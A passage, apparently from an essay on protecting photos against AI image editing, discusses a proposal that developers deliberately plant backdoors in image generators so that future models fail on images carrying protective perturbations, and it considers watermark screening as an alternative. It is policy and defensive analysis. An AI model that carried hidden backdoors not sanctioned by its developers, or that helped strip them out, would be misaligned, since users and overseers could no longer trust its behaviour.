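Salman and colleagues propose a way around the protector's disadvantage of having to act first. They want the companies that build image generators to offer a service that adds perturbations to people's pictures, and to guarantee that these perturbations will also work on the companies' future models. A company could do this by planting a backdoor in each new model, which means deliberately training it to fail on any image that contains one of the existing perturbations.

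The proposal would change developers' incentives. Azure's developers had no reason to keep their recogniser vulnerable to Fawkes, and probably had good reason to make it resistant. Under the proposal, people would still have to protect their images before the developer updates its model, but the developer would supply the perturbation itself and promise to keep it working.

A company gains little by promising that its product will refuse some pictures, which is presumably why Salman and colleagues say policy may have to compel such promises. An open model is harder to cover because a user could retrain it to remove the backdoor. A manipulator could also use an editor from a company that hasn't made the promise.

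A company willing to cooperate may not need a backdoor. The three services in the MIRAGE test already screen each picture before editing it, and they could add a check for a hidden mark that means the owner doesn't allow edits. The mark would still have to survive compression and attempts to remove it, but it wouldn't depend on a weakness that the next model might lack.
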